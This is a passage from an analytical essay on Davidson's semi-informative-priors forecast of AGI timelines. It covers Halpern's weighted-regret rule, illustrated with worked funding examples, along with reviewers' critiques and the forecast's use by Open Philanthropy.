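Halpern thought the biggest gap was that Davidson hadn't considered how anyone would use the probability to make decisions. The standard method is to maximise expected utility. A decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. This requires one probability for each outcome, so a forecaster with several models has to average their probabilities, as Davidson does with his hyperprior.

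Halpern and Leung's rule keeps the models separate. Each model is a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to all the outcomes, and each has a weight. An action's regret in a given outcome is the highest payoff available in that outcome minus the action's own payoff. For each action, the decision maker multiplies the expected regret under each model by that model's weight and takes the largest result. They then choose the action whose largest result is smallest.

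New evidence changes the weights, much as it changes a hyperprior. If the evidence eventually leaves only one measure with any weight, the rule leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility.

In his reply to Halpern, Davidson tries the rule on a funder deciding whether to invest in AI safety research:

| Action | Payoff if AGI is near | Payoff if AGI is far away | Regret if near | Regret if far away |
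|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the funder has five equally weighted probability measures. One assigns probability 1 to AGI being near, and the other four assign probability 1 to AGI being far away. Averaging them gives a probability of 1/5 that AGI is near, so the expected utility is 3/5 for investing and 1 for not investing. A funder who maximises expected utility should therefore not invest. But the worst regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so a funder who minimises weighted regret should invest.

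With these payoffs, investing maximises expected utility when the probability that AGI is near exceeds 1/3, because 3 × 1/3 = 1. Under weighted regret, suppose the "far" measures have a weight of 1 and the "near" measure has a weight of w. The worst weighted regret is then 1 from investing and 2w from not investing, so the funder should invest if w is more than 1/2.

Davidson concludes that weighted regret may favour preparing for AGI when preparation is very important under one reasonable model and the stakes are less extreme under the others. This depends on the downsides of preparing. If investing had a payoff of −2 when AGI was far away, the worst regret from investing would be 3, and the cautious choice would be not to invest.

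The rule also has a problem of its own, because its advice can change when identical measures are merged. The four "far" measures in the example are identical, so the funder could merge them into one with four times the weight of the "near" measure. The relative weight of the "near" measure would then be 1/4, below the threshold, and the funder should not invest, although the evidence has not changed. Halpern says that he and Leung don't think of their weights as a hyperprior, so they need not add them up in this way. But anyone applying the rule to Davidson's forecast would have to decide whether to add the weights, because Davidson splits a 30% starting weight for computation among three rules (5%, 10% and 15%) but gives calendar years 30% in a single rule.

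Adding an option can also change the choice between the original two. Suppose the five measures are separate again, and the funder could also back a project that pays −1 if AGI is near and 4 if it is far away. The worst regrets become 4 for investing, 3 for not investing and 4 for the new project. The funder now shouldn't invest, even though the new project isn't the best choice. Under expected utility, a new option never changes the ranking of the old ones.

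### Does the rule matter for Davidson's forecast?

It depends on the payoffs. Suppose "near" means by 2036, and a funder gives equal weight to Davidson's low, central and high estimates of 1%, 8% and 18%. With the payoffs in the table, the funder should not invest under either rule. The highest expected regret from investing is 0.99, under the low estimate, and the highest from not investing is 0.36, under the high estimate.

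If investing has a utility of 10 instead of 3 when AGI is near, the two rules give different answers. At a probability of 8%, the expected utility of investing is 0.8, still less than the 1 from not investing. But the worst expected regret from not investing is now 18% of 9, or 1.62, so weighted regret favours investing. If the utility is 20, both rules favour investing.

Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest and most standard analysis. He said that comparing decision rules would be exciting further work, but would have required a far more ambitious report that modelled the possible actions and their value if AGI arrived at different times. That is a reasonable defence of the report's scope, but the example also supports Halpern, since a probability of 8% can justify either choice depending on the payoffs.

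### Hanson on scattered assumptions

In his December 2020 review, Hanson complains about presentation. He writes that in an ideal mathematical paper, the abstract and introduction make the assumptions and conclusions clear, so readers who trust the authors to avoid mistakes can skip the rest. In papers that fall short of this, readers have to search for key assumptions scattered through the text.

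Davidson had more than three months between that review and publication, and the published report has a table of its main inputs near the beginning. But readers still have to dig for some details. The table lists a single starting weight for computation, and only an appendix shows that most of it goes to the two rules based on the human brain and its evolution. The shorter companion piece covers virtual successes only in its footnotes.

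The two documents also give different values for an input to the high forecast. The companion piece says the number of AI researchers grows by 16% a year, but the report's appendix lists 11% for the rule that counts research effort. Under that rule, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 25% with 16% growth and 21% with 11% growth. The difference is small, but even a reader who fully trusted Davidson's arithmetic wouldn't know which growth rate to use.

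### A starting point, and what to add to it

Davidson meant his forecast as a starting point, and in 2021 he expected evidence about AI systems to lower its near-term probabilities. In the comments on his Effective Altruism Forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, he said that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would cut his estimate for 2036 to about 4%. The forecaster Nuño Sempere had calculated about 10% from Laplace's rule under the same assumption, and was still tempted to use that rule.

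Sempere also questioned whether Davidson had really kept later evidence out of his starting point. People know that AGI is "highly ambitious" partly because researchers have failed to build it for 65 years. A forecaster who lowers the first-trial probability for that reason, and then counts the failures, uses the same evidence twice. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were much more optimistic, and hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months.

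Davidson answered that AGI would have deserved the description in 1956, since it would automate almost all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range and so made it too conservative. This is a weakness in the thought experiment, because nobody choosing a first-trial probability in 2020 could forget what had happened since 1956.

Open Philanthropy used Davidson's forecast as one of several reference points. *AI Timelines*, by Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by the same years were 8% and 13%. Karnofsky listed them under the "burden of proof", separately from a survey of AI researchers and a forecast based on the computation in the human brain. He concluded from Davidson's report that the arrival of transformative AI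 soon shouldn't be too surprising, because AI has a short history and investment in it is growing rapidly.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the reviewers of Open Philanthropy's reports had some significant disagreements, but said none seemed to show that a report contradicted a clear consensus. This doesn't address Halpern's objection, which was about how to use a forecast. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check of his argument, found that his predictions could justifiably follow from the technical reports, but did not analyse the reviews.

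### Did funders trust it too much?

In an online discussion of Davidson's later work, one critic suspected that funders were giving the report far too much weight. The critic thought Open Philanthropy's timelines were two to three times longer than the median safety researcher's, and argued that the method had failed because it hadn't predicted AI systems at the level of the Turing test. The critic admitted that this was a very crude picture of how funders think.

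The Turing test argument has some force. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and yearly trials from 1957, a goal still unmet at the end of 2020 had only a 1.4% chance of being met in the next five years. Even 1/100 gives only 3%. But the Turing test is easier than AGI, so it should have a higher first-trial probability, and the critic chose it after seeing the progress. A fair test would also count the ambitious goals that researchers have not reached.

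Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made a broader charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He believed that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had bad timelines and underestimated the risk of ruin, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He asked readers to check this before he wrote a fuller critique. His example of a bad timeline was Cotra's forecast, not Davidson's.

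A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, who had some inside knowledge, agreed that OpenPhil's view in about 2020 amounted to a median of roughly 30 years until AGI. But they recalled Davidson's timelines as much longer, and doubted that such beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research. They argued that people usually want to act on shorter timelines because those futures are easier to influence.

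Davidson's numbers support the first point. His central forecast reaches only 20% by 2100, so a funder who expected AGI within about 30 years can't have taken that date from him. The report might still have made funders demand more evidence for short timelines, which is how Karnofsky's "burden of proof" would work. The commenter's second point, like Halpern's, is about payoffs. If the payoff from investing when AGI is near is 20 and the other payoffs stay the same, a funder who maximises expected utility should invest at any probability above 5%. Moving from 8% to 40% would not change that decision.

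AI systems have improved a great deal since 2021. Someone who started from Davidson's 8% and followed his advice to add evidence about these systems would have much more reason to raise that probability now than in 2021.

Nobody can yet check the 8% forecast, and even the outcome in 2036 will be limited evidence of its accuracy. If another forecaster had put the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at 40%, its arrival by then would favour that forecaster over Davidson by five to one. Its failure to arrive would favour Davidson by only about three to two, because he gave that outcome 92% and the other forecaster 60%.
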